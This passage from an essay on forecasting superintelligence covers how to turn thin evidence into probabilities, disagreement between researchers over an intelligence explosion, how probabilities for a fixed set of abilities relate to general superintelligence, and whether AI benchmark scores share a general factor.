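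The drop from 4.2 to 2.6 percent shows what the method leaves out. AI improved enormously between 2021 and 2026, but the calculation counts those years only as six more failures. Davidson deliberately excluded evidence of progress, imagining someone isolated from it, because he wanted a starting point that people could then adjust. He listed the exclusion among the method's weaknesses. By late 2026 the excluded evidence mattered far more than the starting point. The podcast host Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. In November he expected it by 2030. One of his reasons was a report by METR, whose evaluators had spent three months inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

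### Are such numbers too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not act on estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction. They describe the development of superintelligent AI as one of the central uncertainties behind that probability, so much of their argument also applies to estimates of the probability of superintelligence.

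They consider how a forecaster could persuade a skeptic. She could point to past cases, as car insurers do. They suggest that an insurer's estimate might vary by 20 percent with the choice of data, which is good enough for the business. Davidson's two readings of a single class, in the table above, differ by a factor of three. She could also rely on a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand how the size of an impact relates to its frequency, so they can estimate the chance of a huge one that nobody has ever seen. AGI forecasters have had to rely on much shakier assumptions, such as that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain.

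Without cases or a theory, the forecaster has only her own judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. After the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, a quarter of the AI experts gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a probability of 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the expert forecasters gave it a probability at least 100 times lower.

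Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why a good track record may not justify trusting one forecaster over another. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and scores are very bad at exposing exaggerated fears of rare events. They imagine a forecaster who always knows the true probability and a colleague who knows it too but never reports less than 1 percent. On a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably confident which was better. They also argue politically that a government owes people a reason when it restricts them, for instance by stopping companies from publishing their models, and that a guess the forecaster can't explain doesn't count as a reason.

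The argument about rare events has little force against current forecasts of superintelligence, which give probabilities like 20 or 50 percent rather than 1 percent or one in a million, often with deadlines only a few years away. The people who publish them also make many related forecasts that can be checked sooner. Epoch AI reports on 421 people who predicted how AI would develop in 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. They underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized $16 billion when the companies reached $30.4 billion.

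People can therefore measure the accuracy of subjective forecasts about AI, and a forecaster who does badly on next year's questions has less claim to be believed about 2035. But the forecasters' scores didn't help with the long-range question. People who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests this is because someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think AI has far to go, if they doubt that the tests measure what matters.

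Another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that no one who has to make a decision can avoid probabilities. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if superintelligence arrived by 2035, but would do nothing otherwise. On average it pays for itself only if the probability of arrival by then is above 5 percent. A government that rejects the measure because of its cost is acting as though the probability were lower than that, even if no official has estimated it. Evidence too thin to support an estimate of 30 percent is also too thin to support confidence that the risk is negligible.

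This reply is correct, but the government's choice shows only which side of 5 percent it is acting on, not that 7 percent would be a better estimate than 30. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones. Where such policies exist, officials don't need an exact probability. The safety measure in the example isn't one of them, so somebody has to judge whether 5 percent is too high or too low and explain why.

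### Ranges for thin evidence

If the evidence doesn't favor one number over its neighbors, a forecaster could report all the numbers it allows. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, describes an urn with 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the other 70 are red or blue in unknown proportions. Your credence that a ball drawn at random will be black should be 0.3. Your credence that it will be blue shouldn't be above 0.7, but the evidence doesn't narrow it further. Some philosophers think you may then choose any number from 0 to 0.7. Others think a choice would be arbitrary and that your credence should be the whole range, so neither group thinks there is one correct number.

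The range here represents missing evidence, not unsettled words, since the meaning of "blue" is clear. More evidence can narrow it. If a reliable friend told you that the urn holds between 30 and 60 blue balls, the range would shrink to between 0.3 and 0.6.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends something similar for AI catastrophes. He imagines that you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. If you generalize from those sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But you know of only one star, so your evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides might have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Belief and Plausibility differ because you haven't seen the other three sides.

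A single number hides this gap. A forecaster who gives superintelligence a probability of 0.25 might have strong evidence, which Lohn would write as 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance. Or she might have almost no evidence, with 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance, since the evidence for is again a quarter of the total. Only strong evidence would give her a good reason to keep her estimate when someone shows her a new chart. Field's account of vagueness also leaves some belief unassigned, but there it represents outcomes that the words don't classify. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility aren't always lower and upper limits on a probability, especially after an analyst combines the views of experts who contradict each other.

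Ranges have drawbacks too. One, which philosophers call dilation, is that new information can make a good credence less precise. For example, a friend draws a ball from Lyon's original urn, looks at it without showing you, and tosses a fair coin where you can't see it. He then tells you, truthfully, either that the coin shows heads if and only if the ball is blue, or that it shows heads if and only if the ball is not blue. Before he speaks, your credence in heads is exactly 0.5. If he makes the first statement, your credence in heads has to match your credence in blue, so it becomes the range from 0 to 0.7. If he makes the second, it becomes the range from 0.3 to 1. You know in advance that either statement will leave you less sure how likely heads is, so if you had to bet on heads, you might reasonably prefer not to listen.

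A forecaster can also make her range so wide that evidence never narrows it. Davidson's starting figure of 1/300 worked as though there had been one success in 300 attempts, so 64 further failures lower it to 1/364. Ten successes in 3,000 attempts is the same fraction, but 64 failures lower it only to 10/3,064, or about 1/306. A starting figure that represents a billion imaginary attempts would hardly move. If a forecaster tries to be completely open-minded and includes every starting figure between 0 and 1, held with every degree of firmness, her range for the next year still covers everything between 0 and 1 after 64 failures, or after 64,000. To learn from the evidence, she has to leave out some starting figures, and thin evidence gives her little guidance about which.

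Whether a sensible range settles a decision depends on the threshold for acting. A range of 10 to 60 percent is entirely above the 5 percent threshold for the safety measure, so the forecaster can recommend it without a more exact probability. If the threshold were 30 percent, which falls inside the range, she would need a further rule, such as Maximin.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

In November 2026 two researchers who know the evidence well discussed a forecast in public. Daniel Kokotajlo is one of the authors of "AI 2027", and Ege Erdil works at Google DeepMind. According to their host, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they differed mainly over the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent and Erdil at around 20 percent. (In the conversation Erdil said "maybe"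 10 to 20 percent over the next three years.)

Both men had the same story in mind and disagreed about how likely one step of it was, so the description's vagueness doesn't explain the gap. That step, a "software-only singularity", is a version of Good's intelligence explosion in which the supply of computing power and real-world data stays roughly fixed, and better software alone produces perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought the evidence was "not sufficient to give high credence" to this. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, and more likely than not that progress would then speed up a lot. He expected present weaknesses, such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to learn, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

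One step can produce most of the gap, as some invented numbers show. Suppose both men gave a probability of 0.7 to the full automation of AI research in time, but one gave 0.75 to a large enough speed-up after that and the other gave 0.3. Their answers would be about 0.53 (0.7 × 0.75) and 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3). They could agree on every word in the question and every test score to date, and a better definition of superintelligence would not narrow the gap. Evidence about the loop might narrow it, for example if a company held its computing power constant and measured whether each generation of AI speeds up research by more than the last.

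Erdil's doubts are reasonable, because nobody has yet watched such a loop run for long. But a lack of evidence for a high probability doesn't support 20 percent in particular, and could equally justify a wide range. Erdil's own view has also moved. In 2025 Patel interviewed him and Tamay Besiroglu under the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades", but by November 2026 his median date for full automation was 2040. That month Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slowed development down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). His figure is for a different event with a different deadline, so we can't tell from it whether he is closer to Kokotajlo or to Erdil.

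The gap doesn't matter for some purposes. Patel reports that both men thought the difference in probability wasn't huge, and that either figure was high enough to require serious planning. It may matter more in deciding whether to pause AI development now, which Erdil thought was too early to do.

We will know by the end of 2028 whether the event happened, but the outcome will be only weak evidence about whose probability was better. If we take Kokotajlo's figure as 0.5 and Erdil's as 0.2, an intelligence explosion by then would be 2.5 times as probable on Kokotajlo's figure as on Erdil's. No explosion would be 1.6 times as probable on Erdil's (0.8 against 0.5). Someone who began with equal confidence in the two forecasters should end up about 71 percent confident in Kokotajlo if the explosion happens, or about 62 percent confident in Erdil if it doesn't.

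## How is it related to the probability of a system with a fixed set of abilities?

A forecaster can leave out the word "general" and predict that, by the end of 2035, one AI system will outperform the best human experts in each of ten listed domains, such as mathematics, contract law and medical diagnosis. If she names a test and a pass mark for each domain, people who disagree about what intelligence is can still agree on whether this has happened. Her probability for this event is an upper limit on her probability for general superintelligence by the same date, but only if general superintelligence requires outperforming the experts in all ten domains.

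### An upper limit

Suppose it does. Every outcome that contains a general superintelligence then also contains a system that passes all ten tests. Adding outcomes to an event never makes it less probable, so

P(G) ≤ P(S).

Someone who gives S a probability of 0.05 can't give G more than 0.05, whatever else she thinks superintelligence involves. But there is no matching lower limit. If she gives S 0.9, G could have any probability from 0 to 0.9. To get an exact figure, she needs a second number:

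P(G) = P(S) × P(G given S).

The first factor is the probability of a definite event. The second is the probability that, if some system passes the ten tests, there is also a system with everything else that superintelligence requires. People who define superintelligence differently will disagree about the second factor. Suppose she gives S a probability of 0.6, whichever definition she uses. If superintelligence requires only slightly more than the list, P(G given S) might be 0.9, and P(G) is 0.54. If it also requires outperforming organizations of thousands of experts, P(G given S) might be 0.1, and P(G) is 0.06.

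*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) illustrates this gap with an economic model. Its simplest version has two tasks, coding and writing, and a separate ability to coordinate, which determines how well a team's productivity holds up as the team grows. "Supercompetent" AI exceeds every human at both tasks. Superintelligent AI must also exceed every human at coordination, and must coordinate so well that a larger team always produces more per worker. If the fixed set is coding and writing, supercompetent AI has every ability in the set but need not be superintelligent. The gap could be wide in practice. Imas and colleagues cite benchmark results from 2025 in which teams of language-model agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, for reasons such as losing information in handoffs between agents.

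The upper limit fails if superintelligence allows exceptions, as Bostrom's "virtually all" does. Suppose it means beating the experts in at least 95 of 100 domains, and the forecaster's list contains ten of the 100. A system that fails in exactly five domains is superintelligent, but some of those five may be on her list. If she picked her ten at random, there is about a 42 percent chance that at least one of them is. She can be sure only that a superintelligence passes at least five of her ten tests, since it fails in no more than five domains. Her probability for G therefore can't exceed her probability that one system passes at least five of the ten, which is a much weaker limit.

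### One system or many

S requires one system to pass all ten tests. A weaker prediction is that every domain will have some AI system that beats the experts, perhaps a different one each time. One system that passes everything would make this prediction true as well, and the prediction can't come true unless AI succeeds in the hardest domain. So

P(one for all) ≤ P(one for each) ≤ the smallest single-domain probability.

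If the forecaster gives her least likely domain a probability of 0.7, neither of the other probabilities can be higher than 0.7. Adding an eleventh domain can lower them but not raise them, because an AI that passes all eleven tests has also passed the first ten.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which these two probabilities might be far apart. That future has a large collection of "comprehensive AI services" instead of an all-purpose machine. Each service does a bounded job, such as translating text or designing aircraft. Some of them develop new services, so the collection can grow to cover tasks that nobody planned for. Drexler based his case partly on the division of labor. Companies employ different people for organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations because these fields have little in common and people can learn them in parallel.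 He argued that AI developers have similar reasons to specialize, and that an all-purpose agent would add danger without much extra value.

A forecaster who found this convincing might give a probability of 0.6 to there being a system for each ability and 0.1 to there being one system with all of them. But Drexler did not conclude that general AI was unlikely. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of slides, says that "comprehensive" plays the role that "general" plays in AGI, and his longer report says that a broad, well-integrated collection of AI services would itself be general artificial intelligence. So whether the future he describes contains a general superintelligence depends on whether the collection counts as one system.

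The definition in *From AGI to ASI* allows a superintelligence to be a collective with millions of members, so Drexler's collection would probably count if it were capable enough. The definition excludes AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, because each is superhuman in only one domain. Even a product that looks like one system may have specialized parts. Drexler mentions a 2017 translation program whose thousands of small "expert" networks developed their own specialties during training.

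A forecaster could count a collection of programs as one system if it takes a request and delivers the result without a person choosing or combining the parts. Ten programs behind one login would not meet this test if a person had to combine their work. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "patchwork AGI" for general ability that arises from many limited agents, and gives the example of producing a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyze trends, and an orchestrator assigns the work and writes the summary. Without the orchestrator, a person would have to do its job.

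She should also decide whether the collection may hire people. Tomašev and colleagues accept a weaker kind of patchwork AGI that gives narrow tasks to human experts, although they concede that this arguably makes the idea trivial. Hiring people would also make a fixed set of abilities trivial to achieve, since a collection could match the best surgeon by hiring that surgeon, even if none of its AIs had surgical skills.

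The human side of the comparison can also be one person or many. In the model by Imas and colleagues, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Overall competence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low, so each person has a competence of only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each task, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 4 at both tasks would have a competence of 4, which is more than twice that of any individual in the model but less than the team's. It would also lack one of the abilities in a fixed set that required it to beat the best coder at coding.

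When Drexler was writing in 2019, translating French, recognizing faces and playing Go generally required separate networks. A single model can now translate, write software and describe pictures, so the step from a separate system for each task to one system for all tasks looks smaller than it did then.

### The latest date

Suppose AI overtakes the experts at contract law in 2028, at medical diagnosis in 2030 and at comforting bereaved people in 2037. If it keeps each ability, the date for the whole set is 2037, the latest of the three. Faster progress in law wouldn't change that date. A single system with all three abilities can't arrive before 2037, though it might arrive later. If the definition allows one exception, the date for the set is 2030 instead.

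A forecaster's median date for a set of domains, the date by which she gives even odds that AI will have mastered them all, can therefore be much later than her median for any single domain. If she gives AI even odds of mastering each of ten domains by 2032 and thinks the domains are unrelated, her probability that it will have mastered all ten by then is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 1,000. Her median for the set is the date by which she gives each domain about a 93 percent chance.

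### Ten domains at 0.8

Now suppose she gives each of the ten domains a probability of 0.8 that some AI system will beat the experts in it by the end of 2035. (These numbers are invented too.) The probability that AI will succeed in all ten could still be anything from 0 to 0.8. It would be 0 if AI were certain to fail in exactly two domains, with every pair equally likely. It would be 0.8 if AI were certain to succeed in either all ten or none.

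If the domains are independent, she can multiply:

0.8^10 = 0.107.

But independence is hard to believe, because the same companies use similar methods and chips in every domain. Suppose she thinks the main question is whether current training methods will keep working. She gives that a probability of 0.7. If they do, each domain has a 0.98 chance of success, and if they don't, each has a 0.38 chance. Her probability for any one domain is still 0.8, since 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.38 = 0.8. If the domains are otherwise unrelated, her probability for all ten is

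0.7 × 0.98^10 + 0.3 × 0.38^10 = 0.572.

Three forecasters could therefore agree on every single domain and publish 0.107, 0.572 and 0.8 for the set.

The forecaster can also get 0.572 by multiplying ten probabilities, one for success in each domain *given* success in the earlier ones. The probability for the first domain is 0.8. Success there is evidence that the training methods are working, so the probability for the second rises to 0.89. It is 0.94 for the third and almost 0.98 by the tenth. Using 0.8 for every domain would ignore the evidence from earlier successes.

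*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is a well-known forecast of this form. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten probabilities, ranging from 16 to 95 percent, and got 0.4 percent. They admitted that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and that the result would be unfair if they used the probability of each step on its own instead of its probability given the earlier steps, or if they overlooked alternative routes. For example, if a step can be completed in two independent ways, each with a probability of 0.5, the step has a probability of 0.75.

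Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought they had avoided both mistakes. For example, they assumed that a world on track for AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than the world of 2023. Readers can't easily check whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders adjusted every figure enough, because few people have a clear opinion about the chance of a pandemic given that eight earlier steps have happened.

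Their result also depends heavily on which steps they included. They gave the first two, inventing the algorithms and finding a way for AGI to learn faster than people, probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, or 24 percent for both. The other eight steps reduced that to 0.4 percent. Those steps included running costs below $25 an hour, cheap robots, enough chips and electricity, and no delay from war or regulation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were forecasting AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, so an expensive superhuman system in a laboratory would not have counted. Some of their estimates now look wrong, but the sixtyfold drop shows how much a forecast can fall when it requires cheap AI at large scale as well as the software.

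### Counting the domains

If the forecaster's list has 100 domains instead of ten, and she still gives each one 0.8 for the same reasons, her probability for the whole set falls from 0.572 to 0.093. If she then allows up to five failures, the probability rises to about 0.69.

| AI must beat the experts in | Independent domains | Common cause | Perfect dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 of 10 | 0.107 | 0.572 | 0.8 |
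| At least 9 of 10 | 0.376 | 0.689 | 0.8 |
| All 100 of 100 | 0.0000000002 | 0.093 | 0.8 |
| At least 95 of 100 | 0.00002 | 0.689 | 0.8 |

The five exceptions matter more than a large improvement in technology would. Suppose she allows no exceptions and wants to get from 0.093 to 0.69 by expecting better AI in the case where training methods keep working. She would have to reduce the chance of failure in each domain from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 6,400. With the exceptions, her answer is close to 0.7, which is simply her probability that the methods keep working. (Exceptions hardly help if the domains are independent, because AI would then fail in about 20 of the 100 on average.)

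Dividing a domain into smaller ones doesn't always make a list harder to pass. Suppose a system passes the mathematics test if it beats the experts on average across ten branches. It could pass while being very bad at geometry, so listing the branches separately makes the task harder. If the test already required it to win in every branch, listing them separately changes nothing, and the forecaster has to give each branch at least the probability she gave to mathematics as a whole. The 100 domains in the table are therefore a more demanding list than the ten, not just a more detailed description of it.

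Once a definition allows exceptions, people can change the verdict by dividing domains differently. Suppose an AI beats the experts in nine of ten domains, or 90 percent. An enthusiast could divide each of those nine into ten parts, and if the AI wins in all of them, it succeeds in 90 of 91 domains, or 99 percent. A critic could instead divide the failed domain into ten parts, and if the AI loses in all of them, it succeeds in nine of 19, or 47 percent. The AI's abilities are the same in each case, and nothing in nature determines how many domains there are.

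Majumdar notes that adding a single badly chosen task can make a system fail a standard that requires it to pass every task. Stating a permitted failure rate, as his breadth axiom does, gives "virtually all" an exact meaning. For example, if there are 20 equally important tasks and the permitted rate is 5 percent, a system can fail one task and still meet the standard. But someone still has to choose the rate and the tasks.

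The rule for combining scores also matters. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated OpenAI's GPT-5 results on the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues using different kinds of average. The arithmetic mean, which lets strengths make up for weaknesses, gave 58 percent (57 in Hendrycks and colleagues' own table). The geometric mean, which penalizes low scores, gave 16 percent, and the harmonic mean, which penalizes them more, gave 0. The strictest rule, taking the lowest score, also gives 0, because GPT-5 scored 0 on long-term memory storage.

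The 16 percent is somewhat arbitrary because it depends on the tiny positive number that Fourati substituted for the zero, which would otherwise have made the geometric mean zero. Substituting 0.1 percent would have given about 31 percent. But for any set of scores, the lowest score is never above the harmonic mean, which is never above the geometric mean, which is never above the arithmetic mean. So if the pass mark is 90 percent under every rule, the probability of passing is lowest for the rule that uses the lowest score and highest for the one that uses the arithmetic mean. A forecaster who predicts "90 percent across ten domains" therefore has to say which rule she is using.

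### If general intelligence is the capacity to learn

The upper limit on P(G) also depends on defining superintelligence by what a system can already do. Drexler objects that Good's and Bostrom's definitions do this and so leave out part of what people mean by intelligence. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly and an expert intelligent because of what he can do. If an injury stopped the expert from forming new long-term memories, we would still recognize his intelligence when he solved a hard problem. AI developers routinely separate learning from competence when they train a model with a learning algorithm and then release a fixed version that doesn't contain the algorithm.

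If superintelligence means learning far more efficiently than any person, as an extension of Chollet's definition would require, a system could be superintelligent without passing the ten tests. An excellent learner with no legal training, for example, would fail the law test. Drexler writes that a fully general learning algorithm "would enable but not entail" any particular competence.

A system could also pass the ten tests without being superintelligent. A company might train it for years on those ten domains without making it any better at learning an eleventh. Majumdar requires an AGI to benefit from earlier tasks, which is meant to exclude such a "bag of independent skills". He also requires that a system able to do two tasks separately can usually combine them. A system that passes tests in chemistry and law, for example, may still be unable to draft a patent for a new drug.

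Under this definition, P(S) on its own puts no limit on P(G). A forecaster who gives S 0.6 could consistently give G any probability from 0 to 1. She has to consider both the outcomes where some system passes the tests and those where none does:

P(G) = P(S) × P(G given S) + P(not S) × P(G given not S).

If she gives G a probability of 0.5 when a system passes and 0.25 when none does, her total probability for G is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4. She now needs two conditional probabilities, and people who define learning differently will disagree about both.

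She could partly restore the upper limit by putting learning on the list. One test might give the AI and talented people the same unfamiliar task and the same hours of practice, and compare their results. She could also include developing AI for new tasks, which is the job at the center of Drexler's model. A system that did this better than any human team could help extend AI into domains that aren't on the list, although someone would still have to supply the data and computing power for each one.

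### What a pass is evidence of

When passing the tests neither requires nor guarantees superintelligence, it can still be evidence. Its strength depends on how often a system that isn't superintelligent would pass. Suppose an examiner gives a new system a 0.2 probability of being a superhuman learner before she tests it. She thinks such a learner, after ordinary training, would pass all ten tests with probability 0.95, and any other system with probability 0.1. If the system passes, her probability rises to

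(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.70.

If the developers knew the tests in advance and trained the system for them, so that even an ordinary learner would pass with probability 0.6, the same perfect result would raise her probability only to 0.28.

She can make such preparation harder by drawing ten domains at random from a list of 100 after the developers have finished. A system that beats the experts in 80 of the 100 would pass all ten tests only about 10 percent of the time, compared with about 58 percent for one that beats them in 95. Success in ten randomly chosen domains is therefore evidence about the other 90. If the developers knew the ten domains in advance, success would be much weaker evidence about the rest, unless AI systems that are strong in some domains also tend to be strong in others.

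## Do abilities rise together in AI systems?

Suppose an AI system beats the best human experts in ten domains, and a forecaster wants to know how it would do in 90 others. If one underlying ability accounts for most of what AI systems can do, success in the ten is strong evidence about the rest, and "general" refers to something people can measure. If developers have to build each ability separately, she can infer very little about a domain that no developer has worked on. She needs evidence from real systems to judge which is closer to the truth.

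### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that a single general factor explained the pattern. Researchers often calculate this factor as the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variance, a standard measure of how much people's scores differ. The factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

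That percentage depends on how strongly the tests correlate. If there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the general factor's share of the variance is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

With ten tests, the share is 10 percent if the scores are unrelated, 46 percent if r is 0.4, and 82 percent if r is 0.8.

The human general factor is a robust finding. According to Krakauer, different sets of tests produce nearly the same factor, and it predicts school results, job performance and health. But this doesn't show that people have a single capacity that makes them good at everything. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that overlap between tests could produce the same pattern. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test uses 60 of them at random. Two tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 0.6. In a set of ten such tests,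 a general factor would account for 64 percent of the variance, although no general ability exists. Another theory is that abilities help each other develop, as reading builds vocabulary and vocabulary makes reading easier.

The factor also describes only the differences between people. Almost everyone can remember this morning's breakfast, so that ability contributes hardly anything to the factor. A machine without it would still be badly impaired.

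### One factor or eight

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors: comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. The three were far from independent, since comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modeling (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*).

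Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied a much larger sample of models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* and found one general factor and a smaller one for knowledge, reading and writing. Krakauer reports that they preferred to call the general factor a sign of achievement rather than intelligence, which is close to Chollet's distinction between skill and efficiency in learning. Zhu (2026) writes in *One Capability or Many?* that Ruan and colleagues also used such factors in 2024, predicting how well models would do from a few components of the benchmark scores, including as agents that carry out tasks in several steps.

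More recent analyses mostly find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes one such analysis and warns that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors; the largest has 33% of the variance the tests share |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor has 66% of the variance |
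| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | General factor has 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | General factor has 90% |
| Zhu | 96, counting some models at several settings | 12 | General factor has 79% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable because the analysts used different methods and tests. The number of factors also depends partly on the rule for deciding which ones to keep. Zhu mentions that Maimon and colleagues found eight factors, using 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Still, in most of these analyses the general factor explains more of the variation in scores than the 40 to 60 percent typical of people.

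Epoch AI's capabilities index relies on this pattern. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. The model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D))),

which is 50 percent when capability equals difficulty. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, GPT-4 (capability 126) should score about 20 percent and Claude Fable 5 (capability 162) about 90 percent. Epoch AI can use the formula to compare models that never took the same test.

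*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, found that a single number for each model predicts its benchmark scores well. That accuracy is the evidence that ability has one dimension. The existence of the index isn't evidence, because the index was built on the assumption that one number is enough. The paper also concluded that the number cannot fully describe a model. One model may be better at coding and another at interpreting images.

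Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined the variation in scores that remains after accounting for a general component. The general component explained about half the variance, a smaller share than in the table, perhaps because the data also covered video, computer use and a factory-building game. A second component was borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at acting as agents but bad at vision and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the top five were all Claude models from Anthropic; the bottom five were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, so this component probably reflects what one company chose to work on.

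Zhu carried out a more direct test of whether a few abilities reveal the rest. He set aside one benchmark at a time and predicted models' scores on it from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid work or multistep tool use, the average of the other scores explained 77 percent of the variance, and three factors explained 81 percent. So the extra factors helped, but only slightly. (With another family of statistical methods, which fitted less well, they didn't help at all.)

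Explaining 77 percent of the variance still leaves a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. On a test with a standard deviation of 20 points, predictions would typically miss by more than 9 points, compared with 20 for someone who always guessed the average. Scores on a list of tests therefore cut the uncertainty about another test roughly in half.

### Newer models and bigger companies

Vocabulary and long-jump scores would correlate strongly among children aged 3 to 16, because older children know more words and have longer legs. The correlation would largely vanish among ten-year-olds. Correlations between AI benchmarks can be inflated in the same way, because the models compared may have been released years apart and recent ones beat old ones at almost everything. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks but warned that a wide range of release dates pushes such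 figures up.

The general factor shrinks when analysts correct for this, but it doesn't disappear. Krakauer's fell from 90 to 77 percent after he removed the trend over time. Zhu's fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent of the variance the tests share, although his sample was so small that the drop could be due to chance. Kearns corrected for model size instead, and the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Among models of the same age or size, those that do better on one test still tend to do better on others.

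Krakauer thinks the general factor has weakened as companies have begun to specialize. On four benchmarks, it explained 92 percent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 percent among those from the next six months, and 64 percent among later ones. But those groups contained only eight, seven and four models, and four are too few to establish a decline. Zhu still found a very large general factor on a leaderboard from July 2026.

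Removing the time trend makes sense for a customer choosing between two current models, but a forecaster has a reason to keep it. She wants to know whether future systems will be better at everything, as newer systems usually have been so far. She also needs to know why abilities have risen together. Krakauer points out that models train on overlapping collections of internet text and that companies optimize for well-known benchmarks. Both could make scores rise together even if improving one ability did nothing for another.

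Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Early language models seemed to fit the deep world, because training on ordinary web text was enough for them to beat specialized programs at many language tasks. AlphaGo seemed to fit the contingent world, because it was superhuman only at Go. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, so we can't use a large general factor to determine which one we are in.

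The distinction matters most for domains that nobody pays developers to improve. In the deep world, a system that became superhuman at law, coding and medicine would probably also become very good at interpreting for a language with 300 speakers. In the contingent world it might stay bad at this indefinitely, because training it would require someone to collect recordings, and there would be few customers. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to covering more tasks in training, but in the contingent world someone has to pay for each improvement.

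### Coffee mugs and serving code

A general factor is compatible with very uneven abilities. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected 544 simple questions that AI models get wrong. In one, the model looks at a picture and counts the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. In another, it lists the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 groups, each with an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues gave every question to 18 models six times.

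The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. On this measure, the five models averaged 86 percent, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92 percent.

Most of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get all 16 answers right only 61 percent of the time. The real models did better than that because they tended to fail repeatedly on the same few questions. Still, the result reveals another gap in definitions of superintelligence, which rarely specify whether a system has to beat people at a task on average or every time. A hospital that wants an AI to read scans without supervision needs the stricter standard.

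The exam also doesn't show that the best models are worse than people at easy tasks. People got 91 percent of the original questions right after Kelly and colleagues had removed those that fewer than three of four people solved. The researchers had also chosen questions that at least one model failed, so the scores don't measure how often models fail at everyday tasks.

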